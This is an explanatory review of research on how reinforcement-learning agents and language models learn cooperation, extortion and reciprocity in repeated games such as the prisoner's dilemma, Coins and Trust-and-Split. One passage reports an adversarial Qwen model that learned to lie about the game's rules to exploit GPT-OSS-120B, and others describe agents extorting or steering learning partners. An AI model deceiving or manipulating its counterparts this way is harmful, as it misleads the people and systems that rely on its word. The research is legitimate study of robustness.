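The player that softens first gains a quarter of a point, even though its partner gains more. The partner can then raise its own score from 1.75 to 2 by softening too. Both players keep having this incentive until they reach k = 3, which is full cooperation. They have it whenever s is positive, meaning that each player lets its partner's score rise with its own. If s is negative, players that adjust selfishly lower k and end up defecting.

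Extortion can also help a population leave defection. An extorter earns as much as the constant defectors around it, so extortion can spread by chance. Once it has spread, players earn more by cooperating with extorters than by defecting. When Hilbe and colleagues removed extorters from simulated evolving populations, average payoffs fell at every population size they tried.

The model shows only how mutual extortion can turn into cooperation, because neural networks don't have to follow strategies of this simple form. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, pairs of A2C extorters also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

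Training with the mixed pool combines all these pressures. The fixed partners keep the agents adaptable, so the other learners can influence them. Play recorded early in training fits this account. Agents began episodes with other learners by trying to extort them, and cooperation rose during each episode. They mostly defected against fixed partners that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

Averaged over ten runs, both PPI and A2C agents cooperated with other learners by the end of training. Continued play with fixed partners may have prevented the relapses seen in the A2C extorter pairs, but the A2C experiments also differed in learning rate and other settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pool.

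### What happens without variety or without uncertainty

Two control experiments tested whether the agents needed varied partners and whether they needed to infer whom they faced. In one, Weis and colleagues removed the fixed partners and trained each agent only with another learner. Both kinds of agent ended in mutual defection. For A2C, the researchers changed only the pool of partners, but for PPI they also replaced the games used to prepare the agents with sequences of random moves, so the PPI result can't be attributed to the change of partners alone.

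The other experiment kept the varied pool but labelled the partners. At the start of each episode, the agent received a fixed partner's cooperation probabilities, or a row of zeros if the partner was another learner. The learners again ended in mutual defection.

The partners in the labelled experiment were as varied as before, so the experiment shows that variety alone was not enough for cooperation. With labels, an agent can choose its reply to a fixed partner from the first round without inferring anything. It can also learn a separate way of playing for when it sees the zeros. Its experience with fixed partners then need not affect how it treats learners, and training with learners becomes much like training without the pool.

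Without labels, an agent has to judge its partner by the partner's moves. Each learner can therefore influence how the other treats it, which makes extortion possible and lets mutual extortion develop into cooperation. With labels, a learner's moves don't affect how its partner classifies it.

An earlier theoretical result also suggests that recognition changes the outcome of extortion. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) studies a family of strategies that includes Press and Dyson's extorters. These strategies normally evolve into less coercive ones, but if they can recognize each other, they can remain stable and keep exploiting other players.

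Weis and colleagues compared full labels with no labels, and half fixed partners with no fixed partners. They did not test unreliable labels, other proportions of fixed partners or narrower pools, so it is unclear how much variety and uncertainty the agents need to learn to cooperate. An agent that could recognize another learner by something other than its moves might defect, as the labelled agents did.

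### Two learning algorithms

The main result does not depend on a specially designed learning algorithm. A2C, short for Advantage Actor-Critic, is a policy-gradient method in which the network also estimates the total reward still to come. After each action, the algorithm calculates how much better things went than expected:

advantage = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next situation) − (estimated value of the current one)

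The discount factor γ was 0.99, so later rewards counted slightly less. A2C makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Each agent treats its partner as part of the environment and does not explicitly predict how the partner will learn.

PPI instead trains a network to predict entire games, including the agent's own moves, its partner's moves and the rewards. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the total reward Q from each option. It then adjusts the probability p that the network predicts for its own action a:

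new probability of a ∝ p(a) × exp(βQ(a))

With β = 0.01, each adjustment is small. If the network predicts cooperation and defection with equal probability, but cooperation scores 10 points more in the simulations, the agent cooperates with probability 52.5%. The researchers then collect 20,000 games played this way, add them to all earlier games, and retrain the network from scratch. They repeat this for 30 phases.

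The PPI agents had an advantage from the start because they were first trained on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. Their simulations also include the partner's likely reactions, so an agent can estimate how its current move will affect the partner's later cooperation. A2C agents had to learn these effects from reward alone.

Weis and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, PPI training has stable points, where no small change to an agent's network would improve its predictions of the games the agents actually play. The proof does not show that the agents cooperate in these games. Even an agent that predicts actual play perfectly could be arbitrarily wrong about moves that nobody makes, so it could keep avoiding a move because its network wrongly predicts a bad result.

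### Learning-aware agents

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) explains how inferring a partner's strategy can lead to cooperation, using two kinds of learner. A naive learner updates its policy after each batch of games. A learning-aware agent remembers many successive games with the same partner, so it can observe how its actions change what the partner learns. It trains to maximize its reward over the whole series of games.

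| | Meulemans and colleagues | Weis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What adapts quickly | Naive learners, by updating their weights between games | Every learner, by using its memory within a game |
| What learns to exploit this | Learning-aware agents | Every learner, through its weight updates |
| Mixed training pool | Naive learners and learning-aware agents | Random fixed strategies and other learners |
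| Result with only the main learners | Mutual defection | Mutual defection |

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners even when they began as constant defectors. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. A group containing both kinds of learner also learned to cooperate, but a group of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. As in the later study, agents received no labels showing which kind of partner they faced.

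These results also help explain why the agents that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, which anticipate a partner's next learning step, learned to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents cooperated when they looked only a few steps ahead, because the partner they anticipated was still close to the real one, which was trying to shape them in return. Agents that looked many steps ahead anticipated a partner that had already given in to extortion, so they tried to extort each other and both earned little. A new naive learner trained against one of these far-sighted agents did give in.

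Learning to shape a partner requires giving the right weight to delayed effects. Suppose a naive learner plays B games in parallel and then updates its policy from all of them. One action in one game contributes only about 1/B of that update, but the update changes how the learner plays in all B games afterwards. Meulemans and colleagues' algorithm, COALA-PG, accounts for both facts. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives the current game B times too much weight relative to later ones. When the researchers trained the same kind of network with M-FOS, the whole group ended up defecting.

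They also tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of the river-cleaning game. New apples appear less often as dirt builds up and stop appearing once three patches of the river are dirty. Players can clean the river, collect apples or fire a beam that freezes the other player for five steps. Agents that trained only with naive learners got those learners to do more of the cleaning and to fire less often.

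The naive learners still earned more with the learning-aware agents than with agents trained by the comparison methods. This is consistent with extortion, in which the partner receives a poor share but does better than under mutual defection. Learning-aware agents from mixed groups also divided the cleaning more evenly among themselves and fired less often than agents trained by the comparison methods.

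The CleanUp-lite results are therefore some evidence that the mechanism can work beyond the prisoner's dilemma. They do not test the simpler training method that Weis and colleagues introduced, because that method has no separate naive learners. The studies also share three authors, so they are not fully independent.

### Cooperation with strangers remains untested

The learners that cooperated in Weis and colleagues' main experiment had trained together. The researchers did not pair the final agents with learners from separate training runs or learners trained by another method. The fixed strategies they used to test adaptation also fell within the range of the random training pool, so they are a weak test of how an agent treats a new kind of partner.

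An agent that finds the best response within a game should cooperate with a partner that strongly reciprocates. It should also learn to exploit an unconditional cooperator, since defecting is more profitable. The high rate of defection against partners unlike tit-for-tat suggests that the agents did learn this. They may therefore be selective, like an agent that probes its partner and cooperates only if the partner can punish defection.

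When two learners extort each other, each can gain by softening its demands. Cooperation is harder to reach with a fixed extorter because it never softens, so an agent that simply adapts to it may accept the smaller share for as long as the two play. Weis and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in agents trained only with fixed strategies. Their final agents also trained with other learners that tried to extort them, which might make them more resistant, but the researchers did not test this by training a new adversary against them.

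Such a test would need to record both the agent's earnings and the adversary's. In the second experiment, the PPI extorter earned more than its partner but less than it would have under mutual cooperation, so its earnings alone would not have shown that the outcome was unequal.

Mistakes could also undermine cooperation between two agents that infer each other's intentions. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies agents whose intended moves sometimes go wrong. If one agent mistakes an accident for hostility and retaliates, the other correctly recognizes the retaliation as deliberate and retaliates too, so accurate inference keeps the conflict going. Play with tit-for-tat did not break down this way, because tit-for-tat follows a fixed rule and forms no beliefs about its partner. The agents in that study differed from Weis and colleagues', but the result shows why tests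 with fixed partners cannot replace tests between two adapting agents.

Weis and colleagues used only the two-player prisoner's dilemma with small networks and 100 rounds. In that game, an agent can see exactly who defected and respond in the next round. In a larger group, punishing one defector may also hurt cooperators. When cooperation takes a long sequence of actions, an agent may find it harder to recognize what its partner is doing. The researchers suggest that the method could extend to large foundation models, which already adapt to information in their context, but they did not test this. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of the method or an extension to another game.

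Two later studies apply related ideas to more games. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that predicts how its partner will respond to each possible move. The agent estimates the partner's reward by applying its own value estimates with the two players' roles reversed. It has one policy for increasing the players' combined value and another for reducing the partner's, and it switches between them depending on whether the partner cooperates.

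A frozen agent of this kind led standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. Morri and colleagues tested their approach in the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt, Traveler's Dilemma and CleanUp-Lite. Their result is evidence that modelling a partner's responses helps, but the cooperative motive comes from the design, whereas in Weis and colleagues' experiment it arises from selfish training with varied partners. The role reversal also requires both players to have the same available actions and similar incentives.

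In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a rule for updating an agent's policy after each match. The rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. The initial training pool gives 40% weight to self-play, 40% to naive learners, 10% to agents that almost always cooperate, and 10% to agents that almost always defect. In tournaments across five games, the resulting agents had the highest average normalized score. The other entrants included established shaping methods that were not in the initial training pool.

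This is closer to a test with strangers, but the training is less selfish than Weis and colleagues'. In self-play, Lee and colleagues give both copies the average of their returns, which directly rewards a good joint outcome. They also note that training the rule to maximize the agent's return does not by itself make the rule robust to opponents trained against it, so they added six rounds of training in which new opponents learned to profit against the current rule and then joined its training pool.

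## Training agents to reciprocate and testing them against exploiters

Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate through selfish training with varied partners. Other researchers have designed agents to reciprocate, either by programming when they should retaliate or by changing what their training rewards. Several of these agents have been tested against newly trained adversaries, and some were trained without varied partners.

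### Switching between two policies

A designer can write tit-for-tat for the prisoner's dilemma in one line. In a game like Coins, no single move is labelled "defect", so an agent has to learn what cooperation and defection look like and how to recognize them in a partner. Lerer and Peysakhovich handled this by running self-play twice. They got a cooperative policy when both players received the sum of their rewards, and a defecting policy when each player received only its own reward.

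During a game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps an account of what its partner gains by departing from it. After each of the partner's moves, it calculates:

debit = (partner's expected return after its actual move) − (partner's expected return after the cooperative move)

The agent obtains both estimates by simulating the game forward from each move, assuming that the two players cooperate from then on. The debit is about one point if the partner takes a coin of the agent's color and about zero if the partner only takes an unusual route to its own coin, so harmless differences in style do not count as betrayal.

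When the running total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. The agent then returns to cooperation, whatever the partner did in the meantime. A constant defector can therefore exploit it again after each punishment, and Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making successive punishments harsher. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets a partner gain more from defecting before the agent punishes it.

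The method also worked in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains one point and the opponent loses two. The players do best jointly if neither scores, and the cooperative policy gently hit the ball back and forth. Two selfish agents lost an average of 7 points each, two cooperators lost 1, and two switching agents lost 2. The switching agents' conditional cooperation came from the programmed switch, as they had not trained with a varied pool in either game.

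### Random and uncertain loyalties

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents that learned to retaliate without being programmed to. In each training episode, an agent's reward was a random mixture of its own payoff and those of other players. One episode might weight its own payoff at 70% and its partner's at 30%, while the next might count only its own.

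In Baker's version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses 2 points and its partner gains 4. In a single round, an agent prefers to cooperate if it gives more than a third of the weight to its partner's payoff, and to defect if it gives less. Over many episodes, each agent is sometimes friendly and sometimes selfish, and it meets partners of both kinds.

Each agent sees these weights with random noise added, and the amount of noise is drawn separately for each agent. An agent that cannot tell from the noisy weights whether its partner is friendly has to judge by the partner's moves. For testing, Baker rewarded each agent only for its own payoff and showed it these weights without noise, which restores the ordinary game.

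Agents trained selfishly ended up always defecting. Baker's agents cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. This is evidence of reciprocity, but it doesn't closely measure how much a defector could gain. In one analysis, Baker counted an agent as reciprocal if it defected just one more time in ten rounds against the defector than against the cooperator.

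Agents learned to cooperate only when their uncertainty was private. When both agents received the same noisy information, they learned to always defect. When the amount of noise was equal but each agent saw different noisy values, they cooperated with each other but often also kept cooperating with a constant defector. Weis and colleagues' agents likewise stopped cooperating when labels told them what kind of partner they had.

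Reciprocity also became much more stable when each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version of itself during training. These replacements mattered even more in a three-player version, where agents took turns playing in pairs while the third watched. Some agents there learned to defect more often against a stranger they had seen defecting against others.

Baker also tested the agents in Cleanup and Harvest, two grid-world social dilemmas. They reached high collective rewards, but the uncertainty made no difference. Baker reports only collective reward for these games, so the results do not show whether a selfish newcomer could have exploited the agents.

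### How Advantage Alignment works

Advantage Alignment builds reciprocity into the learning rule. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* by assuming that the partner learns to maximize its own return and chooses an action more often the more return it expects from that action. The partner's return depends partly on what the agent does later, so when the agent treats its partner well after a helpful move, that move becomes more valuable to the partner and therefore more frequent.

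Like A2C, Advantage Alignment makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, but it adds a second term to the advantage:

credit for the agent's action in round t = Aₜ + βγ Bₜ (Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ), summed over earlier rounds k < t

- Aₜ is the agent's own advantage in round t, the ordinary selfish part of the update.
- Bₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round, which is positive if the round went better than expected for the partner.
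- The sum in parentheses records how well earlier rounds went for the agent, with recent rounds counting more because the discount factor γ is below 1.
- β sets the strength of the added term. At β = 0, the update is purely selfish.

The sign of the added term depends on the agent's recent record and on how the current action affects its partner.

| Earlier rounds, for the agent | Action that benefits the partner | Action that harms the partner |
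|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

For example, let β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that cooperating in round 2 has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. A selfish learner would learn to cooperate less. If the agent's advantage in round 1 was 2, the sum is 1.8 and the credit is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 1.43, so the agent learns to cooperate after being treated well. If its advantage in round 1 was −2, the credit is −3.43, and it learns not to cooperate.

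In the prisoner's dilemma, small networks trained with Advantage Alignment learned something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, Foerster and colleagues' 2017 method multiplies the two players' advantages in a similar way. The computation required by the 2017 method grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for large language models. Advantage Alignment needs only a small change to a standard update.

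They also prove that the added term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so the term does not move a pair of agents that has fully settled into it. The rule makes cooperation more likely during learning but does not guarantee it.

### Three games for language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues applied the method to language models, using three two-player games of ten rounds each. One is the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, but the moves are called A and B and the game is not named, so that a model could not recall advice about it.

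In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. One kind of item is always worth more to the first player, one is worth more to the second, and one is worth the same to both. The players state at the same time how many of each they want. If they ask for more than ten of one kind in total, they share those items in proportion to their requests.

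Players cooperate by leaving each item to whoever values it more and asking for half when they value it equally. If both players ask for everything, each gets five of every item, even the ones it values little.

Trust-and-Split adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins, and each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both request coins. They do best together if they reveal their hands honestly and let the winner take all the coins, since each is equally likely to hold the winning hand. They see each other's hands and requests after the round, so they can punish a lie in later rounds.

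The table gives average payoffs per round, calculated from the rules. For Trust-and-Split, it assumes that both players tell the truth about their hands.

| Game | Both cooperate | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 68.3 | 141.7 | 82.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 25 | 52.5 | 27.5 |

All three games are social dilemmas in the strict sense. Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by ordinary selfish self-play. Every model ended at or near the payoff for mutual defection in every game, including those that earlier training had left fairly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, the models told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

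The Advantage Alignment experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, and made two additions to the method. The first estimated advantages by playing groups of games with identical random draws and comparing each game's return with the average of the others, so that luck in the hands or item values cancelled out. The second was a buffer of earlier versions of the agent, which served as its partners in half the games. In the other half, its partner was the current version.

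The learning rule requires the partner's advantages, so the trainers must know both players' rewards during training. Once trained, the agent can act without access to its partner's rewards or private information.

### Play with cooperators, defectors and copies

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with constant cooperators. Against a constant defector, they lost the first round and then defected. The table shows average payoffs per round in the other two games over eight training runs, with the first-named player's payoff first. The cooperators and defectors are fixed programs in Split No-Comm and language models in Trust-and-Split, where cooperators were trained on the sum of both players' rewards and defectors on their own reward.

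| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment agent and its copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

The agents resisted defectors well. In Split No-Comm, an agent that cooperated fully in the first round and then defected would earn 81.1, and the defector would earn 88.4. The trained agents earned 82.0 and the defectors 86.5, so the agents lost no more than they would have by cooperating only in the first round.

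The agents treated unconditional cooperators less well. Tit-for-tat would have given each player 127.5 in Split No-Comm, but the agents took 134.0 and left their partners 102.7. Part of this gap comes from two of the eight training runs, which produced agents that were always greedy. If those two agents each took 141.7 and left the cooperator 68.3, the other six would still have averaged about 131, and their partners about 114. The selfish part of the learning rule still favors taking more from a partner that does not retaliate.

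In Trust-and-Split, the agents again earned more than the cooperators, but both sides earned less than the 50 points that full cooperation would have given them. Some of the missing points therefore went to neither side.

A simpler alternative is to explain to an untrained model what cooperation means in the game and tell it to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in either of the other games.

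Most partners in these tests were extreme types or copies. Piche and colleagues paired agents only within the same numbered training run, so the results do not show whether two reciprocating agents from different runs would cooperate. In Trust-and-Split, even the cooperators and defectors came from the same base model, which probably made their messages easier to understand than those of an agent built on a different one.

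### Adversaries trained against language models

A harder test is to freeze an agent and train a new partner to profit from it. Piche and colleagues first froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, at low reasoning effort and trained another copy of Qwen to maximize its own reward against it in Trust-and-Split. Qwen did poorly for about 50 training steps, then began to exploit the larger model, and the gap between their rewards kept widening.

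The adversary learned to lie about the rules. When it had scissors and its partner had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and its partner should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In one published exchange, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner was deceiving it. An adversary trained against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, learned a similar trick after about 150 steps, though the researchers had the budget for only one run.

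When the frozen partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new learner could not gain an advantage and learned to cooperate. This is much stronger evidence of resistance to exploitation than the matches with fixed defectors, because the new learner could look for any weakness. However, the published curve averages eight runs, and if the frozen agents included the two greedy ones, cooperation would not have been the best reply to those two.

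The comparison also favors the Advantage Alignment agents because they had practiced the game extensively, while GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano had not been trained on it. Those two are 2025 models that ran with little reasoning, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But reasoning does not always make up for a lack of practice. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained to maximize its economic gains in two-party bargaining. In held-out negotiations, it earned more than twice the reward of larger models, including GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort.

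An agent that resists exploitation while frozen might still become vulnerable if its owner keeps training it on new interactions. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a language model can learn to steer a partner that is still learning. In several repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, these models led their partners towards outcomes that maximized the steering model's payoff. They could also steer partners towards cooperation in Stag Hunt and in a modified prisoner's dilemma.

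### What past selves add

Piche and colleagues removed one part of their method at a time and trained three agents for each version. The table gives the average reward when an agent played with a copy of itself.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without past selves | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing games that share random draws | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
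| Without the alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Constant defection, for comparison | 1.00 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Without the alignment term, every run turned greedy in every game, even though the agents still played half their games against past selves. This is the clearest evidence here that varied partners alone do not produce reciprocity. A selfish learner's past selves differ in how much they cooperate, but their training did not teach them to punish defection. The early, more cooperative versions may have made greed more profitable. Saved checkpoints were more useful in Overcooked, where an agent could not gain by exploiting a weaker partner.

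With the alignment term present, past selves mattered in one game, Split No-Comm, where all three runs without them ended in greed. The full method failed in about a quarter of runs, so three failures in a row would occur by chance only about once in 64 times. Past selves probably prevented a collapse there by stopping the agent from adapting only to its latest version. In Trust-and-Split, the runs without past selves did just as well as the full method.

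Piche and colleagues tested only one kind of variety in co-players. They did not try selfish training with a pool like the one Weis and colleagues used, so their result does not rule out that a different pool could replace the alignment term in language models.

### Failed runs and another model family

Even the full method was unreliable. In both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs produced greedy agents, and one run became unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. In the failed runs, the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words during play drifted from those used to update it. The updates became less accurate, and the model began to break the required answer format. A developer could detect a greedy agent by having it play a few games with a copy of itself, so these failures mainly add to the cost of training.

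The method also needed a different β for each game: 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. Smaller values tended to leave agents greedy. Larger values let an agent increase the alignment term by doing badly itself, because multiplying two negative advantages gives a positive number. The researchers chose the smallest value that reliably steered agents away from greed, so they had to know what good play looked like.

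They then trained Olmo3 7B Instruct, from another model family, on Trust-and-Split with the same settings as Qwen. All three runs failed. After about 400 steps, the model's word choices became increasingly random and its answers malformed. Different settings might fix this, but so far the successful results come from a single model family.

### Teaching a selfish learner to cooperate

Morri and colleagues returned to the older idea of switching between two policies. Their method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, does not need the partner's reward even in training. If Q(x, y) is the agent's estimated return when it plays x and its partner plays y, and b̂ is the response it predicts to its own action a, the two policies maximize:

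cooperative value = Q(a, b) + α Q(b̂, a)

defecting value = Q(a, b) − α Q(b̂, a)

Here b is the partner's action, and α weights the second term, which estimates the partner's return by swapping the players' roles.

Morri and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. With α = 1 and a single round, cooperating with a cooperator has a cooperative value of 3 + 3 = 6, compared with 4 + 0 = 4 for defecting. With a defector, cooperating has a value of 0 + 4 = 4, compared with 1 + 1 = 2 for defecting. The cooperative policy therefore cooperates with everyone, which makes it easy to exploit.

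The switch is meant to prevent this. After each step, the agent calculates its shortfall, meaning how much less value the partner's action brought than it would expect from a cooperative partner, and updates a running total:

total = max(0, previous total + shortfall)

When the total passes a threshold, the agent follows the defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, resets the total to zero and cooperates again. Small losses add up, but the total cannot fall below zero, so a partner cannot build up credit for later defections. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent instead counts what the partner has gained and adjusts the length of the punishment to match.

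The researchers tested the agent with selfish learners trained by PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. One of the games was Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players earn that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. Each player gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other, but together they earn the most when both name 10.

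In the table, the column for the cooperative policy gives the agent's reward first and the PPO learner's second. The other columns give the two players' combined reward.

| Game | Two PPO learners | Cooperative policy only | Frozen switching agent | Switching agent that keeps learning | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.7, 3.7 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 2.9, 3.8 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
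| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 4.9, 8.5 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

The frozen switching agent taught the PPO learner that cooperating earned more reward. This also tested the agent against an adversary, since the learner was maximizing its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair earns a total of only 4 when one player defects, so a total of 5.99 means that the learner had almost entirely stopped defecting.

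The frozen agent's two policies came from self-play, again without a varied pool. The version that learned alongside its partner did nearly as well in two of the games. Both kinds of agent faced only PPO learners in these tests, so the results do not show how they would perform with other types of partner.

The benefit was less clear in CleanUp-Lite, the small river-cleaning game. The combined reward was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 for a PPO learner with the switching agent, and 18 for a PPO learner with an agent that used only the cooperative policy. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The switching agent tried to fire its freezing beam about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 for cooperative agents playing each other. Its partner cleaned somewhat more, but punishment loses some of the reward that cooperation would produce because a frozen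 player can neither clean nor pick apples.

### More than two players

Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players because then only one other player could have caused a loss, and punishment affects only that player. They leave larger groups to future work. Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching agent was also designed for two players.

Advantage Alignment has a version for larger groups. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the formula adds up the current advantages of all co-players and multiplies the total by the agent's record of past advantages. That record does not show which co-player caused a loss, so after one has taken too much, the resulting term discourages actions that benefit any co-player, including those that cooperated.

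Duque and colleagues tested a trained agent in Commons Harvest Open, a seven-player Melting Pot game in which apples stop growing back if players pick too many in one place. Five copies of the agent played with two exploiters held out of training. The agent scored 1.63 on Melting Pot's scale, and the best alternative scored 0.94. The apple bushes also survived longer with this agent than with selfish learners or learners trained on the group's total reward.

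This result is the best evidence that the method can work in a group, but it comes from the most successful of ten trained agents. Five of the seven players were copies of that agent, so much of the score reflects how well the copies restrained themselves. The score does not show how much the two exploiters took, or whether the copies treated the exploiters differently from how they treated each other.

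## Willing cooperators who expect different terms

A reciprocating agent has to recognize defection, which is harder when its partner is willing to cooperate but has a different idea of a fair split. Each agent may treat what the other considers fair as defection and punish it, so both lose although neither is selfish. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes the underlying problem as normative disagreement, which arises when separately trained agents follow incompatible principles for choosing among outcomes that benefit both.

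### One game with several fair answers

Suppose Ann and Ben repeatedly choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, Ann gets 4 points and Ben gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Meeting at either concert is an equilibrium, and no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Stastny and colleagues call a game a bargaining problem when it has several such equilibria and the players rank them differently.

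| Principle | Rule | Choice | Ann, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Make the total as large as possible | Always Bach | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | Make the lower payoff as large as possible | Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Nash | Make the product of the payoffs as large as possible | Toss a shared coin | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Give both the same fraction of their best payoff | Toss a shared coin | 3, 1.5 |

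All four principles are impartial, because swapping the players' names would not change the verdict. If Ann is utilitarian and Ben is egalitarian, she always goes to Bach, he always goes to Stravinsky, and both score zero. They also score zero if Ann is egalitarian and Ben is utilitarian, even though each then insists on the concert the other prefers.

A better learning algorithm would not settle which terms the agents should cooperate on. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes choosing between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining principles as "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser".

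The problem disappears in symmetric games. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, a coin toss worth 2.5 to each player would satisfy every impartial principle. The prisoner's dilemma and Coins are also symmetric, so success in them is little evidence of how an agent handles disagreement over terms.

### How fair play can look like defection

In the concert game, Ann and Ben may keep going to different concerts forever without either punishing the other. Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching agent, for example, punishes a partner for what the partner gains by departing from cooperation. In Ann's place, it would not punish Ben for going to Stravinsky alone, because he gets 0 there and would have got 1 at Bach.

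Punishment starts when the terms one player considers fair include something the other counts as a gain from defecting. Suppose that in each round Ann and Ben can do a joint project, worth 4 to her and 1 to him, or Ben can do a job alone, worth 3 to him and nothing to her. Doing the project every round gives the highest combined payoff. Alternating between the project and Ben's job gives each player an average of 2 per round.

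If Ann is utilitarian and Ben wants equal shares, Ben takes the solo job every other round. Ann counts each solo job as a defection that gains him 2 points, and punishes him by refusing to join the project. In Ben's view, she has broken off a fair arrangement, so he retaliates, for instance by refusing to work with her at all.

If Ann wants equal shares and Ben is utilitarian, neither sees a reason to punish the other. Ann would let Ben take the solo job, but he joins the project every time. They earn 4 and 1.

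### Self-play and cross-play scores

Stastny and colleagues tested agents in four games. The repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coins each have one obvious form of cooperation. The other two were the concert game and an asymmetric version of Coins. In asymmetric Coins, the players can take a "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, while only the player of its color can take a "disagreement" coin. Always taking the cooperation coins gives the highest total reward but favors one player. Under a principle that penalizes inequality, the other player may sometimes take a disagreement coin.

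One type of agent used Foerster and colleagues' method of anticipating the partner's next learning step. The other was a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching agent. Its cooperative policy maximized either the total reward or the total minus a penalty for inequality, and its punishment policy minimized the partner's reward.

The researchers scored each pair from 0, for failed cooperation, to 1, for the best possible result under one of the principles. They used whichever principle gave the pair the higher score, so agents did not lose points for favoring equality over the total.

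In the prisoner's dilemma and Coins, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, cross-play lowered scores slightly when agents had the same principle and sharply when their principles differed. The agents using Foerster and colleagues' method had no explicit principle, but in the concert game separate training runs settled on different concerts. Normative disagreement can therefore arise by chance, without any designer choosing a standard of fairness.

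The table gives cross-play scores for switching agents in the asymmetric version of Coins. The rows show the principles that the agent in one role accepts, and the columns show those that the agent in the other role accepts.

| | Total only | Equality only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

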